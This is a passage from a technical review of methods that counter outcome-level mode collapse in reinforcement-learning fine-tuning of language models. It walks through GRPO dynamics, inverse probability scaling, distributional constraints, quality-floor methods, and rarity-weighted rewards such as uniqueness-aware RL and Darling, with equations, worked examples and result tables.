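Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cause in the course of training. A model samples a common outcome more often than an equally good rare one, so the common outcome receives more reinforcement. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p and advantages a (here, reward minus average reward), idealised training without sampling noise gives

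$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Correct outcomes with equal rewards have equal advantages, so training increases the odds of the more common ones over the rest. Suppose a model starts with 40% on correct answer A, 10% on correct answer B and 50% on wrong answers. Solving the equation numerically shows that the odds of A to B rise from 4:1 to about 30:1 by the time the model is right 99% of the time. The optimum with a KL penalty would have kept them at 4:1.

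Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling collapse inevitable under this objective and arguing that a KL penalty only opposes it. The advantages approach zero as the model stops making mistakes, so the drift slows, and the odds reach about 300 to 1 only at 99.99% accuracy. The derivation also leaves out the penalty, which pulls the odds back towards those of the reference model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation* includes a simulation with 100 possible actions, in which GRPO with any positive β covered both of two equally rewarded regions.

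Real training adds sampling noise. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) studies GRPO without a KL penalty. In that setting, every policy that always answers correctly is equally optimal. In a simulation with three correct outputs, GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary one even when all three started with equal probability. One output gained an early lead by chance, and the lead then grew. The same effect could explain the runs that settled on 2.

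Noise also makes a rare strategy hard to recover. If strategy B has a probability of 0.5%, only about 4% of groups of eight answers contain it, and the other groups have no answer that reinforces it.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability:

$$\tilde r(o) = \frac{r(o)}{p(o)}$$

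In idealised training, the probabilities then settle in proportion to the original rewards, so outcomes with equal rewards become equally likely regardless of their starting probabilities. The GRPO version estimates p(o) from the outcome's frequency in the group and sets a minimum for this estimate to prevent extreme rewards.

Suppose a group has six correct answers that use strategy A, one correct answer that uses strategy B and one wrong answer, and each strategy counts as an outcome. Each A answer receives a reward of 1/(6/8), or 1.33, and the B answer receives 8. The group average is 2, so GRPO now makes the A answers less likely, even though they are correct.

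Sinha and colleagues tested the method on puzzles whose valid answers are all known. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that Gemma 3 4B found after training, averaged over five runs.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Boolean expressions that fit the data | 9.5 | 60.7 |

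These gains are large, but the method is sensitive to its settings. With the same minimum probability, recovery on the causal puzzle was 43.9% with groups of 16, 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64.

The puzzles also come with a rule for when two answers are the same, which maths solutions in ordinary prose lack. If every complete text counts as its own outcome, eight different texts each have a frequency of 1/8. The scaling then multiplies every correct reward by eight, and GRPO's standardisation cancels the change. If the final number counts as the outcome, all correct solutions share one outcome, and the method still can't distinguish A from B.

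Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, use distribution matching instead. For each group of sampled answers they set target shares, with α controlling how strongly the shares favour high rewards:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

Li and colleagues add a term to the GRPO objective that penalises the squared difference between these shares and the policy's relative preferences, which they calculate from the average log-probability per token. On optimisation problems such as finding short tours, solution quality relative to a conventional solver rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9%. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. These results are evidence of better solutions but not of more kinds of solution, because Li and colleagues did not count strategies and their model had lower entropy than the one trained with GRPO.

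### Eight wordings against one

The benefit of equal probabilities to a user depends on what the method makes equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues define a good solution distribution as one in which "all high-reward samples have a high probability", and they prove that their method gives every sample (a complete answer) above the threshold the same probability. The abstract of the published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), refers to "high-reward regions", but if all samples above the threshold are equally likely, a region's total probability depends on how many of them it contains.

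The effect on strategies is inferred from this definition, and GX-Chen and colleagues do not test it. Suppose strategy A has eight correct wordings, as in the opening example of the two policies, and strategy B has one. If all nine answers are equally likely, A gets eight ninths of the probability and B gets one ninth. Whether that is an improvement depends on the reference model. In the table, A's eight wordings are always equally likely, and the model always answers correctly.

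| Policy | Share of B | Entropy over complete answers | Effective number of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model that prefers A by 99 to 1 | 1% | 3.05 bits | 1.06 |
| Reference model that uses A and B equally | 50% | 2.50 bits | 2.00 |
| All nine answers equally likely | 11% | 3.17 bits | 1.42 |

After MARA, a user would see B more often with the first reference model but much less often with the second, even though entropy over complete answers had risen.

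The imbalance could be far greater in practice, because the number of possible wordings grows exponentially with length. If each step of a solution can be phrased in two ways, a ten-step method has 1,024 wordings and a five-step method has 32. Giving every wording equal probability favours the longer method by 32 to 1. A verifier that checks only the final number would also accept rambling texts that happen to end with the right number, and MARA gives the largest bonus to the correct texts to which the reference model assigns the lowest probability.

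An experiment by Sinha and colleagues comes close to testing this point. On a grid, 35 paths led to one outcome and 7 to another, and both outcomes earned the same reward. If every path were equally likely, one sixth of the samples would reach the second outcome. After training with GRPO, almost 100% of samples reached the first. Inverse probability scaling kept the two outcomes at similar frequencies. The researchers had chosen to count outcomes rather than paths, and the policy still used only a few of the available paths to each outcome.

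Lochab and colleagues give a reason why B's share matters. If a change in conditions makes some correct answers unusable, and nobody knows in advance which ones, giving all correct answers equal probability keeps the most probability on usable answers in the worst case. But if all of strategy A becomes unusable, spreading probability equally over texts leaves one ninth of it on usable answers, compared with half if it is spread equally over strategies. Their analysis of collapse treats each y as a cluster of solutions that share a strategy, which would give B half, but a verifier that checks final answers can't identify those clusters.

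MARA's algebra would also give B half if the bonus used the reference probability of the whole strategy rather than of a single text. Someone would first have to name the strategies, and the training program would need a way to recognise them.

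## Stating the desired mix as a constraint

Once someone has named the strategies, they can also say how often each should appear. A teacher might want half of a model's solutions to use strategy B. Training a language model to meet such a request goes back to *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020; ICLR 2021). In this method, the user picks features of a text and sets the average value of each feature over everything the model writes. Training then aims for the distribution that meets these conditions and is otherwise as close as possible to the original model's.

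A pointwise constraint, as Khalifa and colleagues call it, applies to each text, for instance that it must be about sport. A distributional constraint applies to the output as a whole, for instance that half of the texts mention a female character. A reward that scores each text separately can encourage a model to meet pointwise constraints but can't express distributional ones, because no single text can meet or break a condition about the proportion of texts.

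### The closest distribution with the right mix

For a single prompt, let φ(y) be 1 if answer y uses strategy B and 0 otherwise, and let m be the share of B that the user wants. The target distribution p minimises

$$\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y p(y)\,\varphi(y) = m, \quad \sum_y p(y) = 1$$

The standard technique gives each condition a number called a Lagrange multiplier, here λ for the share of B and ν for the total. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each p(y) is zero:

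$$\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1 - \lambda\varphi(y) - \nu = 0$$

Solving for p(y) and collecting the constants into Z gives

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda\varphi(y)}$$

This is an exponential tilt of the reference model. With several features, the exponent is a sum with one λ per feature. The divergence is convex in p and the conditions are linear, so there is only one minimum.

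If the reference model uses B with probability s, the tilt multiplies the odds of B by $e^{\lambda}$:

$$\frac{m}{1-m} = e^{\lambda}\,\frac{s}{1-s}$$

If a model uses B 10% of the time, raising that share to 50% requires $e^{\lambda} = 9$, so λ = ln 9, or about 2.2. This multiplies the probability of each B answer by nine relative to each A answer. After dividing by Z = 1.8, every B answer is five times as likely as before and every A answer is five ninths as likely.

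Within each strategy, the wordings keep their relative probabilities. The number of wordings therefore does not affect the mix. B gets half the probability even if it has one wording and A has eight.

The formula has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with λφ(y) in place of R(y)/β. With a constraint, the user sets the share of B and works out λ from it, whereas with a penalty the share follows from the rewards.

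To find λ, Khalifa and colleagues sample texts from the original model, weight each one by $e^{\lambda\varphi(y)}$ and adjust λ until the weighted average is close to m. If 900 of 1,000 samples use A and 100 use B, weighting each B sample nine times as heavily as each A sample gives A and B equal shares. But if none of the samples uses B, no value of λ can give B any share.

### Training towards the target

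The formula for p gives the relative probability of any two complete texts, but a language model has to write one token at a time. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a policy $\pi_\theta$ to imitate p. Let P(y) be the tilted probability before division by Z. For each text y from a sampling model q, the update to the parameters θ, with step size η, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{P(y)}{q(y)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

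Dividing by q corrects for drawing the texts from q instead of p. On average, the update has the same direction as supervised training on texts from p, which minimises the forward KL divergence from p to the policy. *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints* (2021) points out that the update also resembles a policy gradient, with P(y)/q(y) in place of the reward.

At first, q is the original model, so in the example the ratio is 9 for a B answer and 1 for an A answer. Since A answers are nine times as common, the two strategies receive equal weight in total. The trained policy replaces q whenever it is closer to the target than q is. Once q matches p, the ratio is 1.8 for every answer and B has no further advantage, whereas an ordinary reward for B would stay the same however common B became.

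### Half the biographies about women

Khalifa and colleagues first tested pointwise constraints on GPT-2, a small early language model, and compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning. For a constraint requiring "very positive" text, they sampled 10,000 texts from each trained model. With reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism appeared 4,418 times, and another appeared 3,560 times. Each example they print from their own method appeared once. Across 17 pointwise constraints, the KL-penalised model met the requirement slightly more often than their method did, but its texts were less varied.

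For distributional constraints, they used a GPT-2 model further trained on Wikipedia biographies. The table shows three of their six experiments, with results as percentages.

| Experiment | Feature | Wanted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender balance | Women | 50 | 7.4 | 36.7 |
| Four professions at once | Science | 40 | 1.5 | 20.1 |
| | Art | 40 | 10.9 | 31.6 |
| | Business | 10 | 10.9 | 10.2 |
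| | Sports | 10 | 19.5 | 11.9 |
| Scientists only, half of them women | Science | 100 | 1.2 | 74.7 |
| | Women | 50 | 7.4 | 28.8 |

The paper's text gives 35.6% instead of 36.7% for the first result. With either figure, the share of women rose about fivefold but stayed well below half. Reaching 50% from 7.4% requires multiplying the odds by 12.5, and training multiplied them by about 7.3.

Part of the shortfall may come from the calculation of λ. Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting it when the squared error fell below 0.01, so with one constraint they could have been aiming for little more than 40%. This tolerance can explain at most half of the 20-point shortfall for science, so the rest must have arisen while training the policy.

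Khalifa and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 could learn this kind of constraint through ordinary fine-tuning. From a million GPT-2 texts, they kept the roughly 5,000 that contained the word "amazing" and fine-tuned the model on them. The resulting model produced the word less often than the model trained with their own method. They take this as a reason to doubt that the architecture learns such constraints easily, but allow that many more examples might help.

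### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Kruszewski and colleagues use the pointwise form of the same idea. The feature is correctness, and its required average is 1, so their target is the reference distribution with the wrong answers filtered out. They do not specify a mix of methods, but they measured the variety of commands and earlier theorems used in their models' formal proofs. Models with more variety tended to have higher pass@256 and lower pass@1. On one problem they examined, all 16 of the GRPO model's proofs were identical.

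Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, return to distributional constraints with a larger model. One of their two methods, CGM-reward, estimates the tilt much as Khalifa and colleagues do. The other, CGM-relax, needs no estimate of λ. It minimises the squared gap between the actual and wanted averages, plus a KL penalty of strength κ:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varphi(y)] - m\big)^2 + \kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

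The pressure to use B weakens as its share approaches the target m, so the optimal share is below m. With a reference share of 10% and a target of 50%, the optimal share is 41% if κ is 0.1 and 49% if κ is 0.01.

In their language experiment, Gemma-2-9B wrote children's stories about people in various professions. The lawyer was female in only 18% of its stories about a lawyer. Prompting the model to choose men and women with equal probability reduced the imbalance, but much of it remained. Training with CGM-relax left less than a third as much imbalance as training with Khalifa and colleagues' method, though it moved the model further from the original. The effect did not transfer reliably to professions absent from training. Of six such professions, four became significantly more balanced and two less.

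The constraint in this experiment scores a male character as −1, a female one as 1 and an ambiguous one as 0, and requires the average score to be zero. A model that never revealed any character's gender would satisfy it, because the constraint fixes only the average. The requirement to stay close to the original model has to rule out such solutions.

The frequency of rare features remains difficult to adjust. In a simulation with batches of 100 samples, Smith and colleagues tried to halve the probability of a rare outcome. Training removed 80–90% of the error when the outcome's probability started at 1%, but only about half when it started at 0.1%. Large numbers of constraints are also a problem for CGM-reward, which usually had no solution for λ with more than 30. CGM-relax removed most of the error with up to 1,000.

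Two methods from 2026 let the user specify a whole distribution. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to match the shares of several categories to any stated target. They argue that an entropy bonus or a higher temperature acts only on tokens and can only push towards equal shares. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning instead. One version calculates the correct next-token probabilities from a list of all possible outputs. The other trains the model to imitate random draws from the target and needs about ten times as many updates. The first version works only when every output can be listed, which is feasible for numbers with five decimals but not for solutions to a maths problem.

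### Why a fixed bonus is all or nothing

It might seem simpler to add a bonus to the reward for B. Suppose A earns an average reward of 1 and B earns 0.9, and the developer adds a bonus c to every B answer. If b is the share of B, the expected reward is

$$(1-b)\cdot 1 + b\,(0.9 + c) = 1 + (c - 0.1)\,b$$

This is a straight line in b, so its maximum is at one end. The best policy never uses B if the bonus is below 0.1, and always uses B if the bonus is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, a 30% share of B earns the same reward as any other share.

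A constraint can pick out the mix. If B must have at least 30%, the best policy gives it exactly 30% and earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, not counting any bonus. With a multiplier μ for this floor, the function to optimise is

$$L(b,\mu) = 1 - 0.1\,b + \mu\,(b - 0.3), \qquad \mu \ge 0$$

Training maximises L over the policy and minimises it over μ. The solution has b = 0.3 and μ = 0.1. This value of μ means that each extra percentage point of B lowers the reward by 0.001.

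Fixing μ at 0.1 and training as usual would bring back the earlier tie, because L would equal 0.97 for every b. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) warn against this mistake, which they call the "scalarization fallacy", a term from earlier work. They also saw the problem when they trained simulated walkers on a fixed weighting of task reward and diversity. Small changes in the weight abruptly moved the result from high diversity with poor performance to low diversity with good performance.

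### Adjusting the multiplier during training

The usual solution is to update the multiplier along with the policy. After each batch, the training program measures the share of B and changes μ by

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \eta\,(0.3 - \hat b)\big)$$

where $\hat b$ is the measured share and η a step size. The bonus grows while B is too rare and shrinks once B exceeds its floor.

If the policy always jumped to its best response, it would alternate between all A and all B. Each step at all A raises μ by 0.3η, and each step at all B lowers it by 0.7η. These changes cancel out when the policy uses B for 30% of steps. The average mix over training would be correct, but the final model might use only one strategy. Real policies change gradually, which can reduce these swings, but a developer still has to check the mix in the final model.

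*LACONIC* (2026) maximises reward under a limit on the average number of tokens. It penalises length through an adjustable multiplier, which rises when answers are too long. A penalty proportional to length pushed the policy towards extremely short answers, because a shorter answer always receives a smaller penalty whenever the multiplier is positive.

With a KL penalty, the share of B changes more smoothly as the bonus grows, because the optimum multiplies the reference odds of B by $e^{(c-0.1)/\beta}$ instead of switching between 0% and 100%. The table shows the share of B for a reference model that uses it 10% of the time.

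| Bonus for B | No penalty | β = 0.001 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Almost 0 | 0.9% |
| 0.09 | 0% | Almost 0 | 8.0% |
| 0.10 | Any share | 10% | 10% |
| 0.11 | 100% | 99.96% | 12.5% |
| 0.20 | 100% | Almost 100% | 57.5% |

At β = 0.001, the choice is nearly as abrupt as with no penalty. At β = 0.04, a developer could get B 30% of the time with a bonus of 0.154. But the same bonus would give 3.7% on a problem where the reference model uses B 1% of the time, and 72% where it uses B 40% of the time. A fixed bonus can therefore produce a mix, but it can't guarantee the same mix across problems. A single multiplier that responds to the average over all prompts has a similar weakness, since B could reach 30% overall by dominating some problems and never appearing on others.

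### Setting a floor for quality instead

A user may not know what mix they want, but may know how much quality they are willing to give up. Zahavy and colleagues use this arrangement in DOMiNO, which trains several policies for a control task:

$$\max\ \text{Diversity}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{return}(\pi_i) \ge \alpha\,v^* \ \text{for every } i$$

Here v* is the best return and α is the fraction of it that each policy must achieve. One policy trains only on the task and supplies the estimate of v*. In the example with A and B, a policy that uses only B returns 0.9, so it would meet the constraint at α = 0.9 but not at α = 0.95.

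Zahavy and colleagues describe each policy by its average features $\psi_i$, such as the positions and velocities of a robot's joints. Their diversity measure adds up the squared distances from each policy to its nearest neighbour j. For policy i, this becomes an extra reward in every state, where x is the list of features in that state:

$$r_i = x\cdot(\psi_i - \psi_j)$$

The diversity reward is higher in states that take a policy further from its neighbour. Each policy has its own multiplier, which raises the weight of the task whenever that policy's return falls below the floor. The user can also set a target distance, at which the diversity reward drops to zero.

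With α = 0.9, ten policies for a simulated walker learned to stand in visibly different ways, including on both legs, on one leg and with the legs spread. Lowering α gave more diversity, and the policies' returns fell with the chosen floor. To test whether the variety was useful, Zahavy and colleagues changed the walker or its surroundings, tried each policy ten times and kept the best one. After large changes, that policy's return was 1.5 to 2 times that of a single policy trained in the ordinary way. However, they note that maximising distance is not a convex problem, so the usual proof that such training converges does not apply.

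Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, bring a quality floor to language models. Their method, QEMPO, maximises the entropy of complete answers, subject to an average reward at least as high as ordinary training would achieve. The solution is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

QEMPO has no strategy labels, so it measures entropy over wordings. If it measured entropy over strategies, a floor of 0.97 in the example would again give B 30%. The formula also leaves out the reference model, so nothing in it favours a readable solution over nonsense that earns the same reward. A second version, QEMPO-KL, adds a limit on the divergence from the reference model.

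In the experiments, Pan and colleagues chose λ in advance and did not adjust it to keep the reward above the quality floor, so the floor was not really a constraint. Their proof that removing the KL limit increases entropy also does not cover their settings, because it requires a λ of at most about 71 and they used 250.

The table shows results for the larger models on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations. The diversity score averages measures of vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure, and GPT-4o rated quality out of ten.

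| Training | Qwen 7B diversity | Qwen 7B quality | Llama 8B diversity | Llama 8B quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.33 | 7.78 | 39.51 | 7.67 |
| Ordinary preference training | 36.95 | 7.90 | 38.03 | 7.80 |
| QEMPO | 38.72 | 7.92 | 39.24 | 7.84 |
| QEMPO-KL | 38.34 | 7.96 | 39.74 | 7.31 |

QEMPO improved on ordinary preference training in both respects, and did the same for two smaller models. QEMPO-KL's quality on Llama 8B fell below the untrained model's. GPT-4o's score is not the reward in the constraint, but an enforced floor should prevent this kind of drop.

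On maths problems, Pan and colleagues first found that entropy rose too far and reward collapsed, because the model could improve its objective by varying its wrong answers. They then removed the entropy-raising term for wrong answers, much as Yao and colleagues had done. Pass@1 was then about the same as with ordinary training, and pass@k was higher for large k.

### Rewarding four features of a story

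A developer can also name the features and reward variation in them directly, without fixing an exact mix. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) does this in DivLM. The features are genre (nine options), tone (humorous, sombre or neutral), style (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy) and the names that appear in the story. A language model assigns the labels. It agreed with human annotators 90% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92% of the time.

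Before reinforcement learning, the base model is trained on 18 million tokens of fiction. This weakens its ability to follow instructions, so 60% of the difference in parameters between the original instruction-tuned model and the base model is then added back. The resulting model is trained with GRPO on 3,000 prompts, generating ten stories for each.

Each story first receives a quality score, the average of three yes-or-no checks: whether it follows the prompt, is complete and avoids comments about itself. Seriously flawed stories score −1. A story that passes at least two checks also receives a diversity score between 0 and 1, averaged over the four features.

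For tone, the most even split of ten stories is 3, 3 and 4. If a story's tone appears n times in the group, its score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\min(|n-3|,\,|n-4|)}{6}$$

with a small deduction in some cases where too many tones have the same count. If eight stories are sombre and two are humorous, each sombre story scores 0.33 and each humorous one 0.83. The advantage reverses if humorous stories become too common, so this reward doesn't have the all-or-nothing effect of a fixed bonus. Genre and style work the same way. The score for names falls steeply with repetition: a story with one unique name and one that appears in all ten stories scores only 0.03.

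The weights of quality and diversity are fixed, and above the threshold more of one can make up for less of the other. A story that fails one of the three checks but has a diversity score of 0.9 earns 1.57, more than the 1.5 for a story that passes all three with a diversity score of 0.5. DOMiNO would instead increase the weight of quality whenever a policy's quality fell below its floor.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 test prompts, with coverage converted into the average number of categories in ten stories. In one comparison, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos replaced the four-feature reward with the distance between the stories' embeddings.

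| | Original model | Embedding reward | DivLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genres, out of 9 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Tones, out of 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Styles, out of 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Embedding distance | 0.125 | 0.230 | 0.226 |
| Average quality | 0.922 | 0.959 | 0.990 |

The two rewards gave almost the same embedding distance, but only DivLM's increased the variety of tone and style. Human-written stories had an embedding distance of 0.297. The training reward used the same features as the first three rows, so human ratings are a useful check. Three raters compared sets of five stories and gave DivLM 3.87 out of 5 for diversity, compared with 2.95 and 2.82 for two other training methods. They did not rate the original model.

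DivLM remains far from an even mix of genres, since ten of its stories cover an average of 3.4 out of a possible nine. An even mix may also be the wrong goal, because a user who asks for a ghost story has already chosen the genre. The reward gives limited protection against ignoring such requests, because a story that ignores the prompt can pass the other two checks and still earn the diversity score. In the tests, 98.1% of DivLM's stories followed the prompt, compared with 99.7% of the original model's.

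## Extra reward for answers that use a rare strategy

DivLM could reward an even mix because its genres and tones came from a fixed list. Methods for solving maths problems vary from one problem to the next, so nobody can list them all in advance. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model sort each group of answers by strategy during training. Correct answers then count for more if few others in the group share their strategy. They call this uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning.

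### One training update

The model samples eight answers to a problem, a verifier checks them, and the training program computes the usual GRPO advantage z for each. A larger language model, the judge, then reads the problem and all eight answers and groups the answers by strategy. If answer i belongs to a cluster of $f_i$ answers, its new advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{z_i}{f_i^{\,\alpha}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

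The rest of the update is ordinary GRPO, and when α = 0 the whole update is ordinary GRPO. The paper does not report the value of α used in the experiments.

Suppose five correct answers to the divisor problem use strategy A (factorising), one correct answer uses strategy B (listing pairs), and two wrong answers both use a third method. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

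| Answer | Cluster size | Advantage at α = 0 | At α = 0.5 | At α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct A | 5 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| The correct B | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Each wrong answer | 2 | −1.73 | −1.22 | −0.87 |

B's advantage stays the same while A's shrinks, so B's extra reward is only relative. At α = 1, the five A answers together receive as much as the single B answer. This relative gain disappears as B becomes more common, so the method avoids the all-or-nothing effect of a fixed bonus.

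Inverse probability scaling can make correct answers that use strategy A less likely, because it divides the reward before GRPO compares it with the group average. Hu, Wang and colleagues divide after that comparison, so a correct answer never gets a negative advantage. But when every answer in the group is correct, every advantage is zero and dividing it changes nothing. So if a model solves a problem seven times with A and once with B, their method doesn't reinforce B.

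Cluster sizes include wrong answers, so the penalty for a failed attempt is reduced if the strategy is common but not if it is rare. Suppose one of the two wrong answers had used A and the other B. At α = 1, the advantages would add up to 0.19 for A and −0.58 for B, so the update would discourage B on balance, as ordinary GRPO would. Every answer in a cluster has the same weight, so the weighting can change the size of a strategy's total advantage but not its sign. A rare strategy therefore gains only if it succeeds more often than the group's average.

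### More problems solved, and a small test of strategies

Hu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, with judges of 32 to 72 billion parameters from the same model families. The training data were 8,523 maths problems, 7,000 physics problems and 3,000 medical cases. They summarise results with AUC@K, which is roughly the average of pass@k for k from 1 to K. The table gives AUC@K in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

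| Test | Untrained, K = 64 | GRPO, K = 64 | Rarity weight, K = 64 | Untrained, K = 256 | GRPO, K = 256 | Rarity weight, K = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition maths | 13.1 | 11.6 | 16.0 | 30.2 | 27.3 | 33.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, maths | 11.2 | 11.2 | 13.8 | 29.1 | 27.3 | 29.1 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 21.2 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 32.2 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| MedCaseReasoning, diagnosis | 55.5 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 69.0 |

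With K = 256, GRPO fell below the untrained model on three of the four tests, and adding the rarity weight made up the difference. On Qwen3-8B, the rarity weight beat both DAPO and the method that trains only on high-entropy tokens, but on physics its lead over DAPO was only 36.5% to 36.1% at K = 64. The tables have no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Pass@k can rise even if the model uses no new strategy, so Hu, Wang and colleagues also measured coverage directly. They collected human solutions to 20 hard AIME problems, usually three to five per problem, and merged those with the same core plan. Cover@32 is the share of these human methods that appear among the correct answers in 32 samples. The trained Qwen2.5 model covered more methods than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, coverage rose from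 two of the five methods to all five.

This test compares the method with the untrained model but not with the GRPO model, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the rarity weight. The count of human methods is also generous. One problem asks for the number of ways to colour the 12 edges of a two-by-two grid red or blue so that every small square has two red sides. The untrained model found one of the four listed methods, and the trained model found three. As written in the paper's appendix, all three split the problem by the number of red interior edges and add the same five counts, 1 + 16 + 48 + 16 + 1, so a teacher could reasonably call them one method.

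### Darling multiplies diversity by quality

A few months earlier, researchers at Meta and two universities had published a related method called Darling. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, train a classifier to predict whether two answers to the same prompt are equivalent. An answer's diversity $d_i$ is the share of the other answers in the group that differ from it, and its reward is

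$$\tilde r_i = r_i \times d_i$$

The advantage is this reward minus the group average. Darling leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because, with a reward model, that division can magnify tiny, unreliable differences in score.

In the group of eight, each correct A answer differs from three of the other seven, so its reward is 3/7, or 0.43. The B answer's reward is 1, and the wrong answers get 0. The average is 0.39, so the advantages are 0.04 for each correct A answer, 0.61 for B and −0.39 for each wrong answer. If the two wrong answers had also used A, the advantage of a correct A answer would be −0.07, and training would make that answer slightly less likely. Darling can also provide a training signal when all the answers are correct. With seven A answers and one B, the advantages are −0.11 for each A answer and 0.75 for B.

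Li and colleagues chose multiplication because quality and diversity scores have different scales, and in a sum the larger one can dominate. Multiplication also gives a wrong answer no reward, however unusual it is, whereas a sum could still reward its diversity. But multiplication works properly only if quality scores are never negative. With a quality of −1, an unusual bad answer would score −1, while a bad answer similar to most of the group would score closer to zero.

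The choice between the product and the sum made little difference in the experiments. With Llama 3.1 8B, the product had a win rate of 55.2% on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, and the sum 53.2%. On a creative-writing test, the sum scored 69.2% and the product 68.8%. Li and colleagues kept the product mainly because it needs no mixing weight.

### Whether rewarding diversity also raised quality

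The strongest claim for Darling is that rewarding diversity makes the model explore more, which makes its answers better as well as more varied. For writing and general requests, Li and colleagues trained Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real users and used a reward model to score quality. The win rates in the table are based on GPT-4o's judgments, and the last column counts distinct answers on *NOVELTYBENCH*.

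| Model and training | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative-writing win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO without the division | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Llama 8B, Darling | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, untrained | 44.6 | 17.7 | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B, GRPO | 73.3 | 89.7 | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B, Darling | 80.4 | 91.2 | 4.26 |

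The third row shows that much of the quality gain at 8B came from dropping the division by the standard deviation. When both methods drop it, the diversity reward adds 2.6 points on AlpacaEval and 0.7 on creative writing, the latter well within the margin of error. On EQ-Bench, another creative-writing test, Darling raised the 8B model's rating from GRPO's 659 to 905, but the paper reports no GRPO run without the division for comparison. On a set of hard maths and coding prompts, Darling's win rate was 31.1% and GRPO's was 33.9%, with overlapping margins of error.

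The gain in distinct answers is much larger, and the diversity reward clearly produced it. However, the classifier that counts distinct answers on *NOVELTYBENCH* was trained on the same human judgements as Darling's own classifier, so a policy that exploited an error in one might also score well on the other.

The evidence that diversity raised quality is stronger for maths. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 10,000 problems and tested them on four competition benchmarks.

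| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, Darling | Pass@128, GRPO | Pass@128, Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4 | 26.9 | 53.4 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.2 | 36.1 | 60.0 | 70.2 |

The paper's main text reports a 1.9-point gain in pass@1 for the 14B model, but its results for the separate benchmarks give an average gain of 3.9 points. Dropping the division barely changed GRPO's score (23.4% with it, 23.5% without), so it can't explain the improvement. The largest gains in pass@128 were on the hardest benchmark, as expected if the model had tried more approaches. However, three of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and Li and colleagues did not count the strategies their models used.

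### Who decides that two answers differ

Both methods depend on a rule for telling strategies apart, and the two rules conflict. Hu, Wang and colleagues tell their judge to ignore differences in sub-steps. For Darling's maths classifier, Li and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label pairs of solutions. They told it to call two solutions different if crucial intermediate steps differ, even when the general approach is the same.

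Grouping answers more finely favours strategies that have many variants. Suppose three of the five A answers start from 196 = 4 × 49 and two start from 14². A judge that separates them creates two A clusters. At α = 1, every cluster of correct answers receives the same total advantage, so A as a whole receives twice as much as B.

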